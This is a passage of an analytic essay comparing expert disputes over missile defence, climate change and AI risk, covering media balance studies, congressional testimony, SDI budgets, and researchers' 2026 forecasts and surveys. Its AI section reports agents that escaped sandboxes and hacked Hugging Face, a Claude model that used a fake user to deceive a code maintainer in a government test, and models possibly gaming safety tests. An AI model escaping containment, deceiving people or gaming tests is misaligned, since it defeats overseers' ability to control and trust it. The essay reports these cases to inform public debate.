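|---|---|
| Gave human and purely natural causes roughly equal attention | 53% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both sides but stressed doubts about it | 6% |
| Gave only the human contribution | 6% |

In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution to global warming. In 1990 the newspapers shifted to balanced coverage, a few months after the Marshall Institute's first climate report. But Boykoff and Boykoff cite an earlier study which found that government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted source in 1989 and 1990. Those officials often repeated the contrarians' arguments, so reporters may have been following the Bush White House rather than the institute.

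Boykoff and Boykoff also set too strict a standard for the early 1990s. They treated balanced stories as misrepresenting the science from 1990 onwards, but the IPCC did not announce a "discernible human influence" until the end of 1995. A reporter who wrote in 1992 that scientists were unsure whether people had caused the warming so far was close to the truth. The later balanced stories are harder to defend. They were still common in 2002, a year after the IPCC had attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases.

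Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78 per cent of stories about what to do gave cautious and urgent policies roughly equal attention. They called this bias too, arguing that scientists agreed immediate, mandatory action was needed. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepts their finding about the science coverage, objects that this confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do. The objection is right, because whether to pay more for fuel now to prevent damage later is a political choice, and newspapers should report more than one answer to it.

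False balance has since become much rarer. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, examined 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 90 per cent described people as the main cause of climate change, fewer than 6 per cent gave natural causes equal weight and about 4 per cent dismissed the human role. The lowest annual share describing people as the main cause was 82 per cent in 2010, soon after the release of climate scientists' hacked emails. The share was 91 per cent in the New York Times and 94 per cent in the Washington Post, the only newspapers also covered by the 2004 study. Maxwell Boykoff co-wrote both papers.

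However, the newer study left out the Wall Street Journal, which had printed Seitz's attack on the IPCC, so it may overstate the change in the American press. Conservative newspapers in other countries were less accurate than their rivals. At Canada's National Post, one article in five dismissed the human role in warming. McAllister and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Wetts, which found that three American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those supporting it. A newspaper can therefore describe the cause of warming correctly and still give more coverage to opponents of climate action.

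### Counting names

In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (2019), Petersen, Vincent and Westerling searched about 100,000 articles published up to 2016 for the names of 386 prominent contrarians and 386 highly cited climate scientists. They then repeated the search with the 224 contrarians who had published climate research and the 224 most cited scientists.

| Groups and sources | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
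|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group, all sources | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 in each group, all sources | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Across all sources, contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles than scientists, but they had almost no lead in mainstream outlets. Among people who had published research, scientists appeared in 38 per cent more articles than contrarians in those outlets.

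Petersen and colleagues chose the names in a way that favoured the contrarians. They took the contrarians' names from lists of conference speakers, a contrarian report's lead authors and the people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks opponents of climate action. People on such lists are usually active in public, and some were politicians or business people. The scientists qualified through citations, which a researcher can earn without speaking to a journalist.

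There are also far fewer contrarians than climate scientists, so the same names keep appearing. If reporters quoted a group of 10,000 scientists ten times as often as a group of 100 contrarians, the average contrarian would still appear ten times as often as the average scientist. The counts also include articles that mention a contrarian only to criticise him. They show that some contrarians became well known, but not that the press gave their views more space than the scientists'.

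### Who chose the witnesses?

Contrarians could also reach politicians directly, by testifying to Congress. McCright and Dunlap's *Defeating Kyoto* (2003) found 37 hearings between 1990 and 1997 that were mainly about global warming, with 287 testimonies. It followed five contrarians: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer. Baliunas and Lindzen both served on the Marshall Institute's science advisory board.

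The Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994. The five contrarians had testified seven times in the previous five years and testified six times in the next three, so their rate rose only from 1.4 to 2 a year. Testimony from scientists who did not run government programmes or represent industry or environmental groups changed much more, falling from 34 appearances in 1992 to one in 1997. These scientists had once heavily outnumbered the contrarians, but from 1995 the two groups were about level, mainly because Congress heard from so few of these scientists.

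The election explains only part of this. Congress held nine hearings on global warming in 1992, the year of the Rio Earth Summit, and the number of hearings was already falling before the Republicans took over. In 1994, while Democrats still chose most of the witnesses, the contrarians gave a quarter of the scientists' testimonies. McCright and Dunlap classed the heads of government research programmes as administrators, not scientists. Administrators gave almost two-thirds of the testimony in 1995, so mainstream science probably had more representatives than the count of scientists suggests.

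The majority party calls the hearings and chooses most of the witnesses. At a 1995 hearing on the ozone layer, the Republican John Doolittle said he had found no agreement that there was a problem. When a Democrat asked which peer-reviewed work he had consulted, Doolittle named Singer and refused to get involved in "a mumbo-jumbo of peer-reviewed documents". Singer had not yet testified that day, so his testimony could hardly have changed Doolittle's mind, but he gave Doolittle a scientist to cite.

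Democrats have used the same power. After they took over the House in January 2019, its committees held 13 climate hearings in little more than a month, AIP reported, and the science committee's first was very different in tone from those under Republicans. The science had not changed much in that time, so witness counts are better evidence of who ran the committees than of which scientists had persuaded Congress. Still, Republicans could not have held the kind of hearings they did without qualified scientists willing to appear.

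Industry representatives and their allies also testified. In 1997 they gave 14 of the 26 testimonies, and only one of those 14 came from the five contrarians.

### SDI's budget

Political support is easier to measure for missile defence, because Congress voted on SDI's funding every year. The table gives rounded figures for the Defense Department's part of the programme, in billions of dollars. Each American fiscal year begins the previous October.

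| Fiscal year | Requested | Granted | Expert activity before Congress decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | UCS report and Carter's paper (spring 1984) |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | Jastrow's *Commentary* article and booklet; UCS advertisements |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 6,500 scientists pledge to refuse SDI money |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | APS study (April 1987); institute panel calls for deployment in the 1990s |
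| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | Another critical study from the Office of Technology Assessment |

Congress gave the programme more money each year, but always between two-thirds and about four-fifths of what Reagan requested. The APS study, the most authoritative of the technical reports, did not produce a visible cut. Congress granted about two-thirds of the request in the year before the study and a slightly larger share in the year after. The share rose again for 1989, but only because the administration asked for less.

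This does not prove that the experts had no effect. Congress might have granted the full request without the UCS, or half of it without the institute. Both sides were active every year, so there is no year without them for comparison. Other things were changing too, as a December 1985 law required Congress to reduce the federal deficit and Democrats took control of the Senate in January 1987.

Later budget changes followed world events more closely than they followed reports. After the Berlin Wall fell, Congress cut the programme's budget to about $2.9 billion for 1991. It raised the budget to about $4.1 billion for 1992, after Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the Gulf War.

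McCright and Dunlap cite Sidney Blumenthal's 1986 history of the conservative movement, which credits the institute, among others, with helping to advance SDI. The institute may have helped to maintain support for SDI, but Reagan had announced the programme the year before the institute opened.

### Party leaders, the economy and the cost

If experts do not explain most of the changes in public opinion, party leaders may. Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, combined 74 surveys to measure how worried Americans were about climate change in each quarter from 2002 to 2013. Their statistical model allows one influence to act through another. For example, a recession can reduce worry both directly and by pushing climate stories out of the news.

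Signals from political leaders, campaigning by advocacy groups, the weather and the economy all affected public concern about climate change. News coverage did too, but it largely depended on what politicians were doing and on the economy. Publishing scientific information for the public had no measurable effect. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, had reached similar conclusions for 2002 to 2010, but found no effect from extreme weather. The results for politicians and the economy therefore look more secure than the result for the weather, which depends on the period or the method.

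Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared conservatives' doubts about climate change and evolution, two subjects on which scientists agree. Their doubts about climate change depended strongly on how much political news they took in, but their doubts about evolution did not. This suggests that they learned their doubts about the climate from public figures, because if they had distrusted scientists in general, the news should have made little difference to either.

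The public figures who influenced Republican opinion on climate change need not have been contrarians, or even Republicans. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 polls and an automated analysis of news coverage. They found that messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with rising scepticism among Republicans. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 people to test whether such messages could cause the change. They argue that many Republicans became doubtful because Democrats had taken up the issue.

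These studies don't show where the politicians got their arguments. If a contrarian persuaded a senator, who then persuaded voters, the effect would appear in a model of public opinion as the senator's influence. The surveys used by Carmichael and Brulle also began in 2002, long after the institute's first reports, and they measured worry rather than votes in Congress.

The best-known climate vote of the 1990s depended little on doubts about the science. In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 to 0 not to accept a climate treaty that set limits for the United States but not for developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. McCright and Dunlap think the conservative movement, working through think tanks and contrarians, played "a decisive role" in keeping the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. But a senator who fully accepted the IPCC's findings could have voted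 for the resolution, and every Democrat who took part did. The contrarians had also not won over most voters in the 1990s. McCright and Dunlap cite polls from 1998 in which most Americans accepted that warming was a real problem and wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty. An earlier Inkstain post also cited surveys showing that the public accepted the main scientific conclusions.

Cost came up again in later decisions. In 2001 President George W. Bush dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power stations, saying it would be too expensive, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol describes how a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits failed in 2010. Republican senators were united against it, and opponents told voters who were still recovering from a recession that it would destroy jobs.

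Fuel companies had an interest in these outcomes, and they lobbied hard against Kyoto. But BP, Shell, Ford, General Motors and Texaco left the Global Climate Coalition between 1997 and 2000, while American policy stayed much the same. McCright and Dunlap infer that by then the conservative movement mattered more than business. That goes a little too far, since other companies kept up their opposition and those that left the coalition could still lobby in private.

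### How much credit do the experts deserve?

The contrarians probably had their clearest effect on American news coverage between about 1996 and 2002. Reporters needed scientists who rejected the IPCC's findings in order to balance them, and a few people with good credentials were enough. The evidence for an effect on policy is weaker. In December 2002 Bush's officials cited "numerous uncertainties" and called for another decade of research before anything beyond voluntary measures. The institute had given similar advice to wait in 1989, so its argument was still useful to the government. But Bush had already rejected limits because of their cost, and he might have made the same decision with a different justification.

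Britain is a rough comparison. Some of its newspapers, including the Daily Mail, also regularly printed contrarian views. Yet in 2008 Parliament passed a law requiring large cuts in emissions, and only a handful of members voted against it, because the leaders of all the main parties supported it. Contrarians in the press did not stop a policy on which the parties agreed. But Britain differed from the United States in other ways, such as having already replaced much of its coal with gas, so the comparison cannot show how far experts widened the divide between the American parties.

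No study has estimated how many years of delay the climate contrarians caused, or how much funding the institute won for SDI. The influence of private advice is the hardest to assess. We know that Nierenberg briefed White House staff on the institute's first climate report, but not what the staff would have recommended without the briefing.

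## How are AI researchers divided in public?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. By late 2026 Hinton and Bengio were warning that people might lose control of AI, while LeCun called this science fiction.

The argument grew much louder in September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading developer, and claimed in a public post that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post was viewed 150 million times. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) counts at least one such wave of alarm a year since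 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

AI researchers disagree about how soon AI might surpass people, how dangerous that would be, which harms deserve attention first and what to do. A researcher's answer to one of these questions is weak evidence of their answers to the others.

### How soon?

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend mostly on whether AI can take over improving AI. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI, and this might continue for a long time without more computers or data. In the strongest version of this idea, ten years of progress would take about six months.

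Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, debated this on 27 November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives such a loop about a 20 per cent chance of producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

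The two men agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart. Erdil's 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, so one warning from an expert who is right four times out of five would raise it to even odds.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on people's ratings of its answers, has a view closer to Kokotajlo's. In an interview published on 16 November, he estimated a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

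Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects slower change. He and Sayash Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI to the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor were not AI sceptics. He thinks their approach is right "unless and until" something, such as AI that improves itself, breaks the pattern of earlier technologies.

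In a late September note, Narayanan explained why he did not think this was close. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster. He thinks people will keep the work that is hard to specify as a task, and that AI research will follow the same course. Christiano has since cited newer evidence for a speed-up, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month and a November estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This evidence weakens Narayanan's case, though he expected AI to take over well-specified tasks.

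LeCun argued in Seoul on 12 October that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so a superhuman system could not suddenly appear and take control. He also said that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). This exception is large because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software. LeCun thinks AI needs a new design that can understand the physical world. He has founded a company, AMI Labs, so he has a commercial interest in the limits of current models.

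A person can also accept one part of the fast forecast and reject the rest. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Narayanan argues that AI able to improve itself might still not become superintelligent, because it would face bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

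### How dangerous?

On 9 November Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person fighting the American military. Such a takeover would not necessarily mean human extinction, but *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die.

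A week later he gave a number. The risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. His one in three chance of superintelligence assumes roughly the same race. If AI needs superintelligence to take over, the two figures imply how dangerous he thinks it would be:

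P(takeover, given superintelligence) > 0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30 per cent

Hinton shares Christiano's main worry. He told the same audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He said nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. CBS News quoted Bengio on 24 November as saying, "We're racing towards huge dangers."

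Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research group, told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science". In 2023 he had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano's estimate is about a million times higher. A listener who started from Ng's figure would need about ten independent warnings, each from an expert who is right four times out of five, to reach Christiano's.

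Ng estimated the chance of extinction over a hundred years, and Christiano the chance of a takeover over one year. The difference between extinction and takeover explains part of the gap between their estimates, but hardly a factor of a million, especially since Ng's estimate covers the longer period.

The researchers also interpret the same kind of incident differently. LeCun said the agents that hacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and escaped because OpenAI had badly designed the sandboxes, the closed systems meant to contain them. He called such incidents "totally preventable" in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also blamed bad engineering in his interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*.

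Christiano's example was a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'* how Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's maintainer blocked it, Claude created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

Better containment would probably have prevented both incidents, as LeCun argues. But it would not explain why a model tried to deceive someone. The attempted deception worries Christiano, who expects future models to be much harder to contain.

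### Which harms come first, and what should anyone do?

Some researchers who reject the extinction warnings are still alarmed about AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the leading AI companies, argues that AI is already causing harm and that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made matters worse. Yet in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that some of Coxon's claims were true. Ng also wants to prioritise practical engineering risks. Governments do not have to choose between the two kinds of risk. As Constantin points out, the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control in the same paragraph as cyberattacks and disinformation.

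Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal their methods and overtake them. He thinks fixing their security would take months, possibly six to twelve.

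LeCun agrees that many AI companies understand little about cybersecurity, but he opposes slowing development. He thinks that with proper safety standards, AI would be safer to build than a jet aircraft.

Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a realistic plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Narayanan is less worried about an intelligence explosion than either of them, but he would regulate AI development without human involvement, which might cause one. He calls it "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power. He argues that people can keep control of the work by checking it regularly, and that full automation would remove those checks.

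The people who dismiss the warnings disagree about why AI companies make them. Ng says the industry stokes fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. He told a Senate forum in 2023 that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. Jordan calls the companies' proposals to slow down "theater" that would give them an excuse when they disappoint shareholders. LeCun, however, thinks warning of extinction is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Constantin found signs of imitation, not coordination, behind the September wave. These theories also do not easily explain the warnings from Hinton, a retired professor, or from Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and then said, speaking as a private citizen, that OpenAI should stop part of its work.

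### What do surveys of researchers find?

The best-known survey is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Grace and colleagues, working with the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

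Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared for humanity's survival.

Wording also affected other answers in that survey. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, they gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group had found such effects in earlier surveys and kept several versions of its questions to measure them.

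In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) tried a more open approach. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers to ask, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They published the results in March 2026, along with summaries of other surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | 2,778 of about 20,000 invited; 1,321 answered this question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
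| O’Donovan and colleagues (2024) | 4,260 of 99,516 invited | The one thing that worries them most | 3% named existential risk |
| AAAI | 475 members | Whether scaling up current methods will produce AI as general as human intelligence | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 scientists; 8% response rate | Risks and benefits of AI | 41% saw both as high |

The most common worries in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues were malicious use (11 per cent), misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and jobs (7 per cent). Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, the problem Christiano works on, and at most about 7 per cent were most worried about the kind of danger he describes.

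O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. Their result is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3 per cent figure includes only researchers who put existential risk first, so others may also take it seriously.

Few people answered either survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire, and they analysed answers from only 4.3 per cent of those invited. Researchers with strong opinions may have been more willing to reply. The choice of people can make a large difference to the results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was about 50 per cent before the event began.

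All these answers also predate the events of 2026, and researchers might give quite different dates and probabilities today. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A quarter of the experts gave at most a 30 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave at least 81 per cent. The panel answered before the run of mathematical results that Christiano cites.

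### Statements, panels and money

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, but the heads of the three companies did not. As with the Oregon Petition, the signatures cannot show what share of researchers agree.

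Two other bodies were set up to assess evidence rather than to campaign. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. It describes how experts disagree about loss of control over AI and leaves policy to governments. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals and report every year.

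The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. LeCun objects to its influence, and Forlini notes that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. AI companies and their leaders are also paying for both sides of the argument over regulation. In August 2025, investors and executives launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026.

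None of these bodies is an institute of scientists founded to counter another organisation, as the Marshall Institute was founded to counter the UCS. Leading the Future supports politicians, not research. Narayanan and Kapoor have come closest to an organised scientific reply, but they are two academics writing essays and a book. The institute that published their first essay works mainly on free speech.

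### What the public thinks

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, published by Our World in Data in November 2026, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

That figure is not comparable with the 3 per cent of researchers who put existential risk first, because the pollsters named the danger and asked only whether people were concerned. O’Donovan and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving researchers questions from British public surveys. When asked to pick harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more about the benefits. Thirty-six per cent of the British public did not think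 AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers.

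## Does the AI dispute resemble the missile and climate disputes?

The AI dispute resembles the argument over SDI more closely than the climate dispute, because leading scientists disagreed about SDI when nobody had yet built the technology. People who argue about AI often compare their dispute with the climate one, in which a few contrarians and their donors resisted a growing consensus.

| | Missile defence, 1980s | Climate, from 1989 | AI, late 2026 |
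|---|---|---|---|
| Do specialists agree? | Not on whether a useful shield is possible | Partly in 1990, almost entirely now | Not on how large or how close the danger is |
| What is the evidence? | Physical calculations and forecasts of engineering | Measurements, physics and forecasts | Test results, incidents and forecasts about future systems |
| Do the doubters work in the field? | Eminent physicists on both sides, some of them specialists | A few do, but the institute's founders did not | Yes, including a winner of its highest prize |
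| Who pays? | The government funded SDI; conservative foundations funded the institute | Foundations and later ExxonMobil funded the institute | Companies employ many of the experts; donors fund both political camps |
| Where do industry and government stand? | The government wanted the shield | Much of industry opposed early limits; American governments changed sides | Leading developers ask for limits, some investors oppose them, and Washington has not settled on a policy |
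| How soon can anyone check? | Never fully, because nobody built the shield | Over decades | Within months for AI's abilities, perhaps too late for loss of control |

### Reasons to see a likeness to climate

AI companies could lose a lot of money if governments restricted their products, as oil and coal companies could when governments first discussed limits on carbon dioxide. A company that wanted to resist could use doubts that researchers already have. AI researchers have promised too much before and lost funding when they failed to deliver. In 1973, for example, a critical report led the British Science Research Council to slash its support for the field. Some researchers therefore have an honest reason to distrust dramatic predictions, and a lobbyist could quote them accurately without paying them.

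Doubts about AI may also last longer than doubts about climate change. The basic greenhouse effect is fairly simple physics, so evidence could build up until nearly all specialists agreed. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a system more intelligent than people would behave. Keeping the question open would therefore be easier than it was for the Marshall Institute.

Company money can affect researchers who never join a campaign. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry and finds similar strategies. By funding academic research, a company can look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions and scientists' choice of questions, and find academics who already sympathise with it. The tobacco programme that Seitz advised worked in much the same way.

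Experts' financial ties matter more in AI than they did in climate science. Most climate scientists worked for universities and public laboratories, but many of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that sell them. It is less clear which views these ties encourage. A professor whose laboratory depends on a company that warns of extinction may find it easier to agree with the warning than to reject it.

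### Companies that ask for limits

The AI industry fits the climate comparison poorly. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, opposed early limits on emissions, whereas on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI developers all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published the most detailed plan. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wants companies to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so that they can monitor safety from the inside. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed, though some other technology leaders resented the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes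 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asking for strict limits on the same day.

The leading sceptics do not fit the comparison either. Seitz was a solid-state physicist who disputed other people's climate research, whereas LeCun and Jordan are insiders who helped to create the methods behind today's AI. Their expertise does not make them right, since Hinton and Bengio have the same kind and disagree with them.

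Some critics, including Ng, reverse the comparison and suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* expresses this suspicion. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls such theories "clearly false", including the idea that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms.

His best argument is that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and some of them before the industry existed, so commercial interest cannot have caused their belief. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or higher, so the concern is not limited to people paid by AI companies. His claim that such a plot would be "incredibly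 dumb" is less convincing, because companies sometimes adopt foolish plans.

A sincere warning can still bring a commercial advantage. Suppose a company believes that AI is dangerous and proposes requiring a licence that costs $50 million. The rule might reduce the danger, but it would also remove most of the company's competitors, so a listener could believe the warning and still ask for a different rule.

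Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after recent incidents. However, both companies were describing their own conduct.

Political donations have also shifted. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI laws, received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after employees objected. Groups that want stricter rules were raising millions, partly from employees of AI companies.

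The American government has not clearly taken a side. In the TechRadar headline *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, the vice president describes the companies' position, not his own. In October a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks, including losing control of models. People will have more reason to trust the report if its panel is as politically mixed as the one the American Physical Society chose in the 1980s.

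### Is missile defence the closer match?

The AI dispute resembles the SDI dispute most closely in having experts on both sides. Bethe and Nierenberg had both advised the government on weapons, and an outsider could not choose between them on expertise alone. Nor can an outsider choose between Hinton and LeCun on that basis.

The AI dispute also resembles the missile dispute in its secrecy. The American Physical Society's group spent seven months getting its report past government reviewers, and much of the best evidence about AI is inside companies. Hashim and Irwin quote the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describing a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months and claimed to have inside information. Patel replied that people who really believe this "should make this evidence public".

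In both disputes, something might also defeat the tests. The Soviet Union could have hidden its warheads among decoy balloons. AI developers publish the results of tests for dangerous behaviour, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game those tests.

However, the missile scientists shared a set of equations. Jastrow and Garwin could put different numbers into the rocket equation and see why their answers differed, and the UCS could discover that it had counted too many satellites. There is no equation for the chance that an AI system will try to take control. Cotra calls the science of this risk "nascent" and says there are no settled ways to measure it. An outsider who distrusts both sides of the AI dispute therefore cannot check a disputed figure independently, as two readers of Physics Today did in 1986.

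The AI dispute also differs from the missile dispute in who makes each argument. The UCS argued both that a missile shield would not work and that trying to build one would be dangerous. In the AI dispute, doubts about feasibility and warnings of danger come from different people. LeCun doubts that current methods can produce superintelligence, while Christiano fears that developers will succeed. Someone who admires the UCS could cite it in support of either man. The comparison with SDI can help explain why outsiders find the AI dispute so hard to judge, but they cannot use it to decide whom to believe.

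### What forecasts have shown so far

Researchers can test forecasts about AI much sooner than anyone could test a missile shield. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. The table gives some of the results.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
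| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes four times out of five | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: around 2054 | September 2026 |

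The general public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt made one of the few accurate forecasts about mathematics. Gary Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, and so is not a neutral judge. But the list includes Todd's own wrong forecasts, and anyone can check the outcomes. It also includes a success for the cautious side, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that new abilities take a long time to change the economy.

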